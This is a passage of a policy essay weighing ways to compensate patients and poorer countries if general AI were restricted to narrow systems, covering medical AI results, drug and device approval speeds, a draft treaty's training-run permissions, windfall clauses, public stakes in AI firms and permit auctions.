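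This would give a company a reason to make sure patients got the pills and took them properly, which no other method in the table does so directly. It would also require someone to measure how much of a fall in malaria deaths was due to one drug and how much to bed nets, better clinics or a dry year. Companies would argue over the estimates, because each would gain at the others' expense. The full scheme is still a proposal.

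### What narrow AI has delivered

The most useful product so far is software that reads chest X-rays for signs of TB. Many clinics have an X-ray machine but no radiologist. The software gives each image a score, and people with high scores get a laboratory test. Zhi Zhen Qin and colleagues (2021) tried five commercial programs on X-rays from almost 24,000 people at TB centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and compared the scores with laboratory results. All five did better than the three radiologists who read the same images. The programs could also halve the number of laboratory tests while catching at least 90 per cent of cases. They were less accurate for older people and for those who had had TB before.

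In 2021 WHO recommended software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over, so the technology is already in ordinary use. A randomised trial in Malawi suggests that it speeds up treatment. Peter MacPherson and colleagues (2021) assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to usual care, HIV testing, or HIV testing plus a computer-read X-ray. Those with TB began treatment after a median of 11 days under usual care and one day in the X-ray group. Few participants had TB, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

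Protein-structure prediction is at an earlier stage. A drug usually works by attaching to a protein, and chemists can design one more easily if they know the protein's shape. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of proteins from many neglected parasites and bacteria. Researchers at Oxford combined its predictions with laboratory measurements to work out the structure of Pfs48/45, a protein that malaria parasites need in order to spread through mosquitoes, and used the result to help design vaccines.

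But a protein's shape alone doesn't reveal which chemicals will bind to it. Felix Wong and colleagues (2022) took AlphaFold's structures for 296 essential proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* and used standard software to predict which of them 218 antibacterial compounds would bind to. When they checked a sample of the predictions in the laboratory, the predictions were no better than chance. Adding machine learning to the scoring improved them somewhat. Newer programs predict the shape of a protein and a drug together, so this result may not apply to them.

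AI has also found antibiotics more directly. Jonathan Stokes and colleagues (2020) tested 2,335 chemicals on *E. coli* and trained a model to predict which others would stop it from growing. The model ranked about 6,000 known compounds, and 51 of the top 99 worked. One was halicin, originally a candidate for treating diabetes. It killed the TB bacterium in the laboratory and cleared two other infections in mice. The study shows that a narrow model can find useful molecules cheaply, but it did not test halicin in people, and most drugs that work in mice fail in people.

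The products now closest to patients all began before AlphaFold. They include acoziborole, the M72 vaccine against TB, and ganaplacide-lumefantrine, which WHO describes as the first malaria combination without artemisinin. A medicine can take well over a decade to go from an idea to a clinic, so even if AI tools work very well, most of their effect on new drugs for these diseases would be still to come.

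### Would the research have happened anyway?

Additionality is the extent to which a payment brings about something that would not have happened without it. Narrow AI can make up for the loss of general AI only if it goes beyond what people would have had anyway. Computer-read X-rays and AlphaFold do not meet this condition, because both arrived while companies were free to develop general AI. The patient in Malawi would have had the X-ray software whether or not general AI was restricted.

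New funding can also displace existing funding. As industry spent more on dengue, the US National Institutes of Health spent less, and by 2023 its funding for the disease was $50 million below its 2016 peak. This may have been sensible, since other diseases needed the money more, but total spending on dengue research rose by less than industry added. A fund for AI and TB could have a similar effect. If it spent $500 million and other funders withdrew $300 million, total spending would rise by only $200 million.

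A government could guard against this by promising to raise total spending above an agreed level, but it would have to choose that level carefully. Spending on neglected disease research in 2023 was almost $650 million below its 2018 peak. An extra $500 million a year would look generous compared with the 2023 figure, but spending would still be lower than it was before anyone proposed a narrow-only rule.

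Where the money is spent also matters. Devex reports that about 90 per cent of rich countries' funding for global health research goes to their own institutions. If the compensation is also supposed to make up for slower growth in Kenya, salaries and laboratories in Boston do little to help, even if the drugs developed there reach Kenyan patients.

Even research that would not otherwise have happened may help people other than those who lost from the restriction. Poorer countries have many patients with cancer, heart disease and dementia, whom general AI might also have helped. A new malaria drug does nothing for a woman in Lagos with breast cancer. The research therefore makes more sense as a fair share of the gains from AI than as repayment to particular patients.

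### Trials and treatment

AI can shorten the search for a drug or vaccine much more easily than it can shorten the trial, because researchers still have to wait to see who falls ill. M72 would be the first new TB vaccine in a century, and in an earlier trial it gave 50 per cent protection over three years. Its final trial will last five years and involve 60 sites in seven countries. The Gates Foundation is expected to spend $400 million on it, half as much as the world spent on all TB research in 2023.

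This limits both what narrow AI can offer and what patients lose when general AI is unavailable. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and nine more to test and approve. If narrow AI cuts discovery to one year, the drug arrives after ten years instead of thirteen. If general AI could cut discovery to a week, the drug would arrive after about nine. In this invented example, patients wait about a year longer under the rule than they would with general AI, but three years less than they would without narrow AI.

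General AI might do better than that by choosing drugs less likely to fail. DNDi's *Transparency of R&D costs* puts the direct cost of its projects at roughly €4 million to €60 million each, compared with up to €190 million for a new molecule once failures are included. The figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that failures account for much of the cost. If general AI could predict failures that narrow tools miss, the loss would be larger than one year. It might also find treatments that narrow tools never would.

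For many patients, though, the problem is getting a treatment that already exists. Smith (2026) gives the figures for TB in *WHO report*. Of the 10.6 million people who fell ill in 2025, health services diagnosed and reported 8.4 million. Of the 370,000 whose TB resisted the main drug, only 42 per cent started treatment. Treatment succeeds in about 70 per cent of such cases, so it cures roughly 29 per cent (0.42 × 0.70) of people with resistant TB. A new drug that worked in 90 per cent of cases would raise this to 38 per cent if no more people received it, whereas giving the existing drugs to everyone with resistant TB would raise it to 70 per cent.

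On these numbers, a government that wanted to help TB patients quickly would do better to pay for clinics. Shetty reports that spending on TB prevention, diagnosis and treatment was $6.6 billion in 2025, against a target of $22 billion a year by 2027. Money could also help families directly, since 47 per cent of affected households in surveys from 41 countries lost more than a fifth of their annual income to the disease.

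Research is still needed where existing treatments are failing or inadequate. WHO has found confirmed or suspected resistance to the main malaria drugs in at least eight African countries, and more clinics will not fix that. WHO's *TB research and innovation* (2025) says that the world can meet its 2035 targets for TB only with a breakthrough such as a new vaccine. Some narrow AI also helps with delivery, such as the X-ray software that finds people whom clinics would otherwise miss. General AI might help with delivery too, by doing some of the work of the doctors and nurses that poorer countries lack.

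### The miltefosine voucher

A successful drug may still not reach the people it was funded to help. Miltefosine treats leishmaniasis, a disease spread by sandflies whose most serious form is usually fatal if untreated. India approved the drug in 2002, after trials supported by WHO's tropical disease programme. In March 2014 a Canadian company, Knight Therapeutics, obtained American approval for it and received a priority review voucher, which it sold to Gilead that November for $125 million. For comparison, the world spent $39 million on leishmaniasis research in 2023.

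Knight had done little of the original research, and the law did not require it to supply the drug at an affordable price. MSF and DNDi complained that treatment programmes still had trouble obtaining miltefosine. The voucher therefore failed as compensation, because it paid for a drug that already existed and did not guarantee that patients would get it.

Defenders of the scheme reply that Knight did what Congress had asked, because American patients had no approved oral treatment for the disease until 2014. They also argue that a simple, certain reward attracts investors, while conditions on price and supply would make a voucher worth less and leave companies unsure whether they would qualify. Their best example is moxidectin, a drug for river blindness. A small Australian nonprofit, Medicines Development for Global Health, raised $13 million from investors who expected the voucher to repay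 them, and won approval for the drug in 2018.

The moxidectin case shows that vouchers can lead to new work, but it may not be typical. The few studies that the US Government Accountability Office found in a 2020 review showed little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies it interviewed said the vouchers had influenced their decisions, but only one called them pivotal. Companies that receive a valuable reward also have reason to praise it.

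Congress dealt with part of the problem in 2017 by requiring new clinical studies, which makes it harder to claim a voucher for an old drug, but it did not require companies to supply patients. The defenders are right that such a requirement would reduce what investors would pay, but a government using vouchers as compensation would have to accept that, because an approved drug compensates nobody if patients can't get it. The government could issue the voucher only after the company had delivered an agreed number of treatments, or copy DNDi's contract with Sanofi and fix the price before the trials began.

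## Faster approval for narrow medical systems

A tropical-disease voucher rewards a company with a faster review of a different drug. A government could also promise patients faster access to narrow medical AI and the drugs it helps discover. This would probably cost much less than a research fund, since it mainly requires more reviewers and better rules.

Under a narrow-only rule, a developer of medical AI might need permission from the AI authorities to train a model and from a medical regulator to sell the result. The rule would create the first requirement, whereas medical approval is already required and already takes time. Speeding up one approval would not speed up the other.

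### Permission to train a medical model

Most medical AI is small enough to need no permission under the MIRI draft, which does not restrict training runs below 10^22 operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to perform that many operations. The small models in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) took about 6 × 10^19 operations to train in total, less than a hundredth of the limit. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates that three earlier protein models took between about 10^21 and 6 × 10^21 operations each.

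The largest models would need permission, and their number would probably grow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the computation used to train leading protein models has recently grown 3.7-fold a year for models that learn general patterns from sequences, and 2.2-fold for models that predict a specific property such as shape. These rates are uncertain, but a series of models that started at 10^22 operations would reach the ban line of 10^24 in about three and a half years at the faster rate and about six at the slower one.

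For a run between those two limits, the draft sets out the following steps:

1. The coalition's technical body reviews the developer's code and data before the run starts. Its staff can read the data only under supervision, and a log records their access. If the developer doesn't give them enough access, they can refuse the run.
2. The technical body agrees in advance which small changes the developer may make during training.
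3. The American and Chinese inspectors check the code against the approved list at the training facility. Either side can refuse or demand changes.
4. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model. If the model's abilities look worrying, it can pause that run or a whole class of runs.

The head of the technical body could exempt medical technology from the ban line, subject to a veto by the United States or China. For smaller runs, the exemption might give developers a "presumption of approval", meaning the technical body would approve a run unless it found a reason not to.

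The faster approval process could easily develop a backlog. According to MIRI's summary, governments would have five days to respond to an inquiry in a dispute, and the full draft gives them 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspicious site, but neither text sets a deadline for approving a training run. If developers submit 200 medical runs a year and inspectors can handle 150, then after three years 150 runs will be waiting and a new applicant will have to wait a year.

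The presumption of approval might not help much, because it applies to the technical body and the draft doesn't say it binds the American and Chinese inspectors. A government could use its inspectors to delay a model that competed with one of its companies. Hospitals might also hesitate to let foreign officials read patient records, even though the draft forbids inspectors to take data away.

American device regulation shows one way to prevent queues. Companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the national medical regulator, which in return commits to review deadlines and publishes how often it meets them. The FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) shows that the agency met its 90-day target for about 98 per cent of the most common type of device application in fiscal year 2025, not counting days spent waiting for the company.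 The coalition could charge developers similar fees and use the money to hire inspectors.

Faster approval could also create a loophole. If inspectors approve almost anything medical, developers have a reason to describe general models as medical. A model that learns only from X-rays is easy to recognise as narrow, but a chatbot that reads patients' notes, explains test results and plans treatment needs many of the same abilities as a general assistant. Inspectors could test such a model on unrelated tasks, such as programming, and block its release if it did well. The draft already provides for tests of new models, though those tests are meant to help set the limits on training.

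Narrow models can also be dangerous. A system that designs viruses to carry gene therapies might also help someone design a harmful virus. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2 per cent of 1,196 recent AI models in biology. A 2023 White House order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10^23 operations, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. The threshold for general models was 10^26, so biological models faced more scrutiny. A medical exemption would need a check for biological misuse as well as for general abilities, and that would take longer.

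The exemption is also unclear for developers who build on older models, as about a fifth of those in Epoch AI's database do. Further training of a model from before the agreement is capped at 10^23 operations, which is lower than the cap for new models and about 5 per cent of what Evo 2 took to train. The exemption clause refers only to the limits for new models, so the drafters would have to specify whether updates to older medical models qualify.

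Even instant permission might not speed up research much. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data holds back biology models more than a shortage of computing power does. If so, funding data collection and sharing could help patients more than a generous exemption would.

### American approval of AI devices

Software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment usually counts as a medical device. Nearly all AI devices in the United States reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. If nothing similar exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route. Companies with similar products can later use 510(k) by comparing theirs with the new device. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

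For 510(k) applications from fiscal year 2025, the FDA reports an average of 141 days from submission to decision. The agency had the application for 76 of those days and the company had it for 66, usually to answer questions (the figures are rounded). MedTech Dive (2026), citing the investment bank BTIG, gives an average of 156 days for devices cleared in the first half of 2026. Premarket approvals in the same period took an average of 599 days, up from 402 a year earlier, though a few very slow cases raised the average. De Novo decisions took about 260 days in the FDA's offices for neurology and laboratory tests, based on only 21 applications.

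If the FDA did its part of a 510(k) review overnight, the average device would reach the market about eleven weeks sooner. The FDA and the industry have drafted a much more modest agreement, which would lower the target for total time to a decision from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032, according to MedTech Dive. Staffing may matter more than targets, since the agency cut more than 3,000 jobs in 2025 and has since been trying to hire over 2,000 people.

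Companies can ask the FDA for Breakthrough designation if their device could improve the treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or permanently disabling condition. If the FDA grants it, they get earlier advice and priority review, but the legal standard for approval stays the same.

Pre-agreed change plans may be more useful for AI, because developers often want to improve a model after it goes on sale. A significant change normally requires a new application. With a plan, the FDA approves a list of future changes and the tests each must pass, and the company can make those changes without applying again. At 141 days per review, a company that made three of these changes would avoid more than a year of waiting.

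### How much time a faster drug review could save

A drug discovered with AI goes through the same trials and review as any other. The FDA aims to decide on a new drug within about twelve months of the application, including two months of initial checks. For drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition, priority review reduces this target to eight months.

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much faster option, the national priority voucher, with a target review time of one to two months. The company must submit parts of its application early, so some of the work happens before that period begins. Unlike the tropical-disease voucher, it can't be sold. The FDA can award one for a drug that meets a major health need, but also for lowering prices or moving production to the United States. The patients who benefit may therefore not be those who lose from an AI restriction.

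The table shows what each option would save in a programme that takes ten years, or 120 months, under standard review.

| Type of review | Target time | Time saved | Share of the ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 months | None | None |
| Priority | 8 months | 4 months | 3% |
| National priority voucher | 1 to 2 months | 10 to 11 months | 8% to 9% |
| No review at all | 0 | 12 months | 10% |

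Even abolishing regulatory review would save only one of the ten years it takes to develop a drug, because laboratory work and trials take the other nine. Regulators can also shorten the trials. Under accelerated approval, the FDA may allow a cancer drug onto the market because it shrinks tumours, and require the company to show later that patients live longer. This can save years, but patients take the drug before anyone knows how much it helps them.

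A few months can still matter a great deal. If a drug would prevent 12,000 deaths a year, approving it four months earlier would prevent 4,000 deaths, provided hospitals started using it immediately.

### Europe, Britain and poorer countries

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certify medical devices. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate, which often takes more than a year to obtain. The EU's AI Act adds requirements, originally due to apply from August 2027, for this software. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year, and a month later it proposed simplifying the device rules. For drugs, the European Medicines Agency's accelerated assessment takes 150 days instead of 210, excluding time the company spends answering questions. That saves two months, or less than 2 per cent of a ten-year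 programme.

Britain relies partly on other countries' regulators. It accepts many devices certified for the EU, and since 2024 it has offered a 60-day review for some medicines that a trusted foreign regulator has already approved. The British regulator also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and officials work out how to test new kinds of medical AI.

Faster approval in the United States or Britain does little for patients in a country whose regulator has few staff. WHO's prequalification programme, which checks a product's quality, safety and effectiveness, is more useful there. United Nations agencies and other large buyers rely on its list of prequalified products. National regulators can also use WHO's assessment of a medicine instead of doing a full review themselves, and they aim to decide within 90 days when they do.

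Prequalification mainly covers medicines, vaccines and laboratory tests. A WHO recommendation, rather than prequalification, helped spread the software that reads chest X-rays for TB. A government that wanted to compensate patients in poorer countries could pay WHO to assess more products and to extend the programme to diagnostic AI. This would probably help those patients more than faster FDA approval would.

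### Recalls and missing clinical tests

The 510(k) route doesn't require a company to run a new study of its device on patients, and many AI companies don't run one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Most of the recalls were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

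Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance. If 4 per cent of validated devices had a recall, for example, about 10 per cent of the others would.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. Of the 903 devices it followed, 43 were recalled. Devices with no information about clinical studies were recalled at a 39 per cent higher rate than those with published studies, but the plausible range ran from 16 per cent lower to about three and a half times as high, so there may be no difference. The two studies also cover many of the same devices, so they aren't independent evidence.

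Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. Some involve faults that hurt nobody, while a device that misses tumours may never be recalled. Popular devices also have more users to notice a fault. This may partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. The researchers suggest another explanation, that investors push these companies to launch too early.

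Both studies are about missing tests, and neither compares quick reviews with slow ones. A regulator can read the same file faster without asking for less evidence. Tinglong Dai, who led the 2025 study, told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because nobody requires them. He and his colleagues suggest either requiring such studies before clearance or granting clearances that expire unless the company later supplies the evidence. Temporary clearance would suit a government that had promised faster approval, because patients would get the device early and a company that never tested it would have to stop selling it.

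### Which patients would gain

People who need a device similar to one already on sale would benefit first, if their hospital can afford it. They might get it weeks or a few months sooner. Patients waiting for a drug that has just finished its trials could get it four to eleven months sooner. Ben, the patient in the earlier example whose disease general AI might have cured, would not benefit for years if no drug for it had yet reached trials.

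Faster approval doesn't require restricting general AI. The number of AI devices with FDA authorisation rose from under 700 in 2023 to 1,247 by August 2025, according to Healthcare Brew (2025), and the consultancy Emergo by UL reports that the total has since passed 1,300. Change plans and national priority vouchers were also introduced while companies were free to build general AI. Faster review is worth having with or without a restriction, as long as regulators don't accept weaker evidence to achieve it.

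Faster approval is poor compensation because it would also speed up drugs developed with general AI. In the earlier example, a new drug took ten years with narrow AI and about nine with general AI. Cutting ten months from the review would shorten both times equally, so patients would still be about a year worse off under the rule. The faster review compensates them only if the government would not have introduced it otherwise. An exemption for medical training runs does even less, because it only removes a delay that the rule itself creates.

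A restriction could make faster review easier, because it would leave thousands of AI specialists looking for work while the FDA was short of staff. If the government funded the agency to hire some of them as reviewers, patients would benefit from faster approvals that might well not have happened without the restriction.

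## Raising the money: windfall clauses, public stakes and permit auctions

Drug trials, clinics and extra FDA reviewers all need funding. Several groups have proposed raising such funding from the AI industry, because general AI could make a few companies richer than any in history. Under their proposals, companies would promise to give away part of any enormous future profits, or the public would own some of their shares. Governments could also sell permits for the most powerful systems.

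Most of these proposals assume that companies go on to build general AI. A narrow-only rule would prevent that, and the government would then have to raise the compensation money from an industry it had just made less valuable.

### The Windfall Clause

A windfall is profit from AI so large that it is a noticeable share of world output. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI company could keep its profits up to a very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above that with all of humanity. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea in detail. A company would sign a binding promise now, while such profits are unlikely, to give away a rising share of them if they arrive.

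The clause works like income tax bands. Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, so a company that earns more always keeps more. O'Keefe and colleagues use the schedule below as an illustration. The dollar figures assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly the level in 2026.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of profit in this band that the company gives away |
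|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Suppose a company's profit equals 2 per cent of world output, or $2.4 trillion. As a share of world output, it owes:

(0 × 0.1%) + (0.01 × 0.9%) + (0.20 × 1%) = 0.209%

That is about $251 billion, or a little over 10 per cent of the company's profit. Shared equally among everyone alive, it would come to about $30 a person.

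No AI company is close to this. In 2018 Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was the only firm that would have owed anything, and Apple's profit was about 0.06 per cent of world output. Some technology companies have since passed the lowest threshold. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $120 billion in profit before tax for 2024, when the threshold was about $111 billion, so it would have owed 1 per cent of the difference, or roughly $90 million. The clause counts all of a company's profit, so it would have applied even though most of Alphabet's profit came from advertising.

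The specialist AI companies earn much less. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have tens of billions of dollars in revenue but have struggled to make a profit because they spend so much on computers and energy. Even if all their revenue were profit, neither would reach the $120 billion threshold.

O'Keefe and colleagues think distributing the money worldwide is the sensible default, since AI's effects will be worldwide. They don't decide whether each person should get an equal share or poorer countries should get more. Grace, the farm worker in the earlier example, might therefore receive something.

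### Why a company might sign

A promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars can cost a company very little when it makes the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it succeeded, it would owe about $488 billion a year from then on. Because the payments are unlikely and distant, the promise costs the company about $650 million today, at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. That is about 60 per cent more than Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year.

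A company that promises to share its profits might find it easier to recruit researchers who care about AI's effects on society. Governments might also be more reluctant to tax or seize it.

Shareholders could object that a company signing a windfall clause was giving away their money. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires corporate gifts to be reasonable, and its courts have used the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10 per cent of taxable income, as a rough guide. A payment under the clause could exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should consider the cost that seemed likely when the company signed. They compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been an absurd salary at a company that investors valued at $100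 million that year, but the options were probably reasonable when Facebook granted them.

A company might also sign because the clause makes a race to build AI less dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an existing mathematical model of such a race. Each company chooses how much safety to build in, and more safety slows its progress. The fastest company wins, but if its system is unsafe, a disaster may leave every company with nothing.

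Two numbers determine how careful the leading company is. Its lead is the distance between it and the next company, on a scale where making the system completely safe costs 1. Its "enmity" is how bad it considers a rival's victory, from 0 if that would be as good as winning to 1 if it would be as bad as a disaster. When the companies know each other's abilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is:

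lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 100 per cent

If one company leads another by 0.2 and the enmity between them is 0.5, the leader accepts a 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 40 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, because being any more careful would let the other company overtake it.

Now suppose both have promised to give away half the prize, and each values a dollar given away at 80 per cent of a dollar won. Losing is then less painful, because half the prize goes to causes the loser also cares about. In the model, this reduces the enmity from 0.5 to about 0.28 and raises the chance of avoiding disaster to 72 per cent.

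| | No clause | Half the prize promised |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 40% | 72% |
| Leader's expected gain (full prize = 1) | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Rival's expected gain | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Both companies do better with a windfall clause. The leader gives up part of the prize but is much more likely to survive to collect the rest. Bova and colleagues find that companies have more to gain from the clause when the race is more dangerous, for instance because more of them are competing. A leader so far ahead that it can take full safety precautions and still win has no reason to join.

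In this version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This stops a company from staying out while others make sacrifices, but it also lets any one company block the scheme. The model assumes that everyone agrees on how dangerous the race is, but real AI companies disagree about this. It also assumes that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. A company that thought its system was perfectly safe would see the clause only as a loss.

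### Whether courts could enforce the promise

A company that owed $251 billion would have good reason to avoid paying. It might move its profits to another company in the same group, distribute them to shareholders first, or sell its AI to a company that had not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues respond that the clause can cover the whole group's profits and that American law already forbids a company to pay dividends out of money it needs for its debts. They add that the proceeds of a sale would count as profit, so a sale at full value would trigger the payment anyway.

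But if a company with a windfall controlled AI far more capable than anyone else's, it might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues consider this the largest threat to the clause's credibility. They argue, however, that companies benefit so much from a safer race that they have a strong incentive to find ways to bind themselves. They also calculate that companies would rarely want to leave the scheme once they had learned who was ahead.

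That calculation covers only the period before someone wins. While the race continues, the leader benefits from the clause because it makes the other companies less desperate. Once the leader has won, paying no longer makes it safer.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest two measures that might help. Small payments in the 1 per cent band would get the company into the habit of paying and give a court evidence that it meant to be bound. A company could also promise a charity shares instead of cash, by issuing bonds that the charity could convert once profits passed a set level. The charity would then own part of the company and not have to ask for a payment each year. Both measures make it harder to cheat where courts work, but neither would stop a company that could ignore the courts.

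### Public stakes in AI companies

In 2026 American politicians took up a more direct approach, in which the government owns part of the AI companies from the start. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the country's largest AI companies. According to the senator's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent of its shares into a national fund. The tax would cover data centres and advanced robotics as well as AI services. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI business.

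The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, or $350 billion. That is just over $1,000 for each of the roughly 343 million people in the United States. The bill also allows the government to spend this money on health care, education or housing, which would reduce the payments to individuals.

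A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares, and Sanders wants it to be able to slow AI down. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless someone reintroduces it. Companies or their shareholders might also challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

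Another objection is that the bill could weaken competition. American law forbids the same person to serve as a director of two competing companies, because that person could help them coordinate. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that the bill would put representatives with one shared agenda on every AI company's board. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors, but that ban seems hard to enforce when all the representatives have the same official goals.

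President Trump has discussed a voluntary version. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks to give the government 5 per cent of its shares, under a scheme in which other leading AI companies would do the same. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) puts the value of OpenAI's stake at $42.6 billion, based on the price investors paid in March. The model for the scheme is Alaska's oil fund, which pays every resident a yearly dividend. Congress would probably have to approve the plan, and the White House had published no details by July.

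A yearly payout of 5 per cent from OpenAI's shares alone would be about $2.1 billion, or only $6 per American. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 per cent of its shares instead of 50, the fund would hold $700 billion and could pay each person about $100 a year.

Officials have also considered putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", government-backed investment accounts for children, according to a Semafor report described in eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Individual accounts would give people more control than a national fund. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank schemes for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give people. A basic income leaves ownership with the companies, so people have to rely on the government to keep taxing those companies. With a national fund, the government votes the shares and collects the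 dividends on people's behalf. People who own the shares themselves keep receiving dividends even if a company moves abroad.

OpenAI had proposed a "public wealth fund" in April, before Sanders introduced his bill. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its ideas as a starting point for discussion. The Decoder reports that the fund would send the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens. OpenAI did not specify how a government would pay for the fund.

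All these funds would pay Americans. This fits poorly with Sanders's main argument that AI companies owe the public a share because they built their systems on "the collective knowledge of humanity". Much of that knowledge came from people in other countries, who would receive nothing.

### Voluntary giving

Foundations and founders can give money abroad without congressional approval. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It committed an initial $25 billion to curing diseases and to protecting society from AI's risks. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings in the company.

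The foundation's $25 billion would cover about six years of the world's spending on neglected-disease research, but the donors decide where the money goes, and patients have no claim on it. Trammell and Ho rank philanthropy last for this reason, and they know of nobody who proposes to rely on it. Much of this wealth is in AI shares, so its value depends on what investors expect AI companies to earn.

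### Plan A and permit auctions

*AI 2040*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, recommends Plan A, a policy that slows general AI without banning it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and they delay its development until 2040. Companies continue to train general AI and sell access to it, but only in data centres that both governments monitor. The limit on the systems' capabilities rises in stages, reaching about the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s.

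By then AI can do most office jobs, and voters respond by creating a "citizen's dividend". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who worked on the scenario, puts it at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend is tied to how much computing power the world produces, which grows extremely fast. Other countries that join receive access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

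These payments would depend on rapid economic growth. Paying $25,000 to every American today would cost about $8.6 trillion a year, more than a quarter of the country's output. Paying each of them $1.6 million would cost over four times the world's output. The forecasters think AI would make the payments affordable by raising growth to more than 100 per cent a year in some years.

| Source of money | Who pays | Who receives it | Anyone abroad? |
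|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies with enormous profits | Undecided | Probably |
| Sanders's bill | Shareholders of large AI companies | People in the United States | No |
| Stakes discussed by the Trump administration | AI companies that agree to take part | The American public, or children with accounts | No |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Undecided | Citizens | No |
| Voluntary giving | Foundations and founders | Whoever the donors choose | Possibly |
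| Plan A | An economy that general AI has greatly enlarged | Citizens, with a share for other countries | Yes |

A government that limits AI in this way can also raise money by auctioning permits, as some governments already do for carbon emissions. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each want to use up to 40 units of computing power a year for general AI. Each unit would earn Alder $3 billion, Birch $2 billion and Cedar $1 billion. Each company bids what a unit is worth to it, the highest bidders win, and every winner pays the lowest winning bid.

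| Units the government allows | Who buys them | Price per unit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Alder 40, Birch 40, Cedar 20 | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| 60 | Alder 40, Birch 20 | $2 billion | $120 billion |
| 20 | Alder 20 | $3 billion | $60 billion |
| 0 | Nobody | None | 0 |

Permit auctions raise more money under a moderate limit on general AI than under a loose one, because companies bid more for scarce permits. Revenue falls as the limit tightens further, and a ban leaves no permits to sell. Permits therefore suit a policy like Plan A, which allows more general AI every few years.

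### What a narrow-only rule would do to the money

The Windfall Clause pays out if general AI makes a company enormously rich. A narrow-only rule is meant to prevent such AI, so it would also prevent almost any payment. A company that earned $200 billion a year from its existing models would owe 1 per cent of the $80 billion above the clause's threshold, or $800 million. That is about what the world spent on tuberculosis research in 2023. It would be useful, but small compared with the losses of patients who would wait longer for cures.

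Lower thresholds would raise more money, but they would weaken one of the companies' expected reasons for signing, which was that they would probably never have to pay. Their other reason, making the race to build general AI safer, would also weaken if a rule stopped the race. The clause would be easier to enforce because no company would become too powerful for the courts, but there would be little to collect.

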